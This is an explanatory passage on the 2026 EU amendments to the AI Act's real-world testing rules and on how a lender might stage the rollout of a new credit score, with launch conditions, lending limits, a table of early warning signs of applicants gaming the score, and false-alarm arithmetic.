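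The European Union changed the rules in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Article 60 is in a separate chapter, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies can probably use it already. However, according to the regulation, countries have been slow to set up the authorities and procedures the Act relies on.

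The amendments also extended Article 60 to products such as medical devices. A new provision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60a*, lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, including cars and aircraft. Neither change lengthens the tests, so a lender that wants to watch people adapt for more than a year will have to do so after launch, in a staged rollout.

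### Launch conditions and warning signs

A team that has spent a year on a pilot will want it to succeed, so it should set the conditions for each stage of the rollout before seeing any results. Someone outside the team should decide whether the system has met them. A lender might require the new score to beat the old procedure even among applicants who have a high reward and know the full rule. In the two-by-two example, the new score would fail this test. The lender could then change the score, or launch it on a small scale if it had good reason to think the rule would stay hidden.

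Each stage also needs a limit on total lending, because defaults take time to appear. If loans last six months and the number of people who know a trick doubles every month, 64 times as many people will know it by the time the first borrowers who used it default. The lender should either wait for one group of loans to finish before it expands, or lend no more at each stage than it can afford to lose. It can also decide in advance how it will respond to each early sign of gaming, and watch for those signs while the loans are outstanding.

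| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise, but people with the same score repay less often | A recession | Compare with the holdout, and stop expanding if its borrowers repay as before |
| Many applicants score just above the cut-off | People have paid off debts in order to qualify | Verify a random sample from both sides of the cut-off |
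| Many applications contain the same unusual answers | One employer or adviser has helped many people | Interview some of the applicants before approving more |
| Accuracy falls again soon after retraining | Chance, or an outside change | Pause expansion and test the retrained score as a new system |

The last response matters because retraining can cause people to adapt again, a risk described in *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025). A company that retrains its system every month may always be responding to the previous month's gaming.

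Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a lender checks one sign every month and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Lowering the monthly chance to 0.4% cuts the yearly chance to about 5%, but makes real gaming harder to spot. The lender could use the 5% threshold to trigger an audit and the 0.4% threshold to stop the rollout. It must also be able to return to the old procedure, which is easier if it has kept a holdout, because some of its staff will still use that procedure every day.
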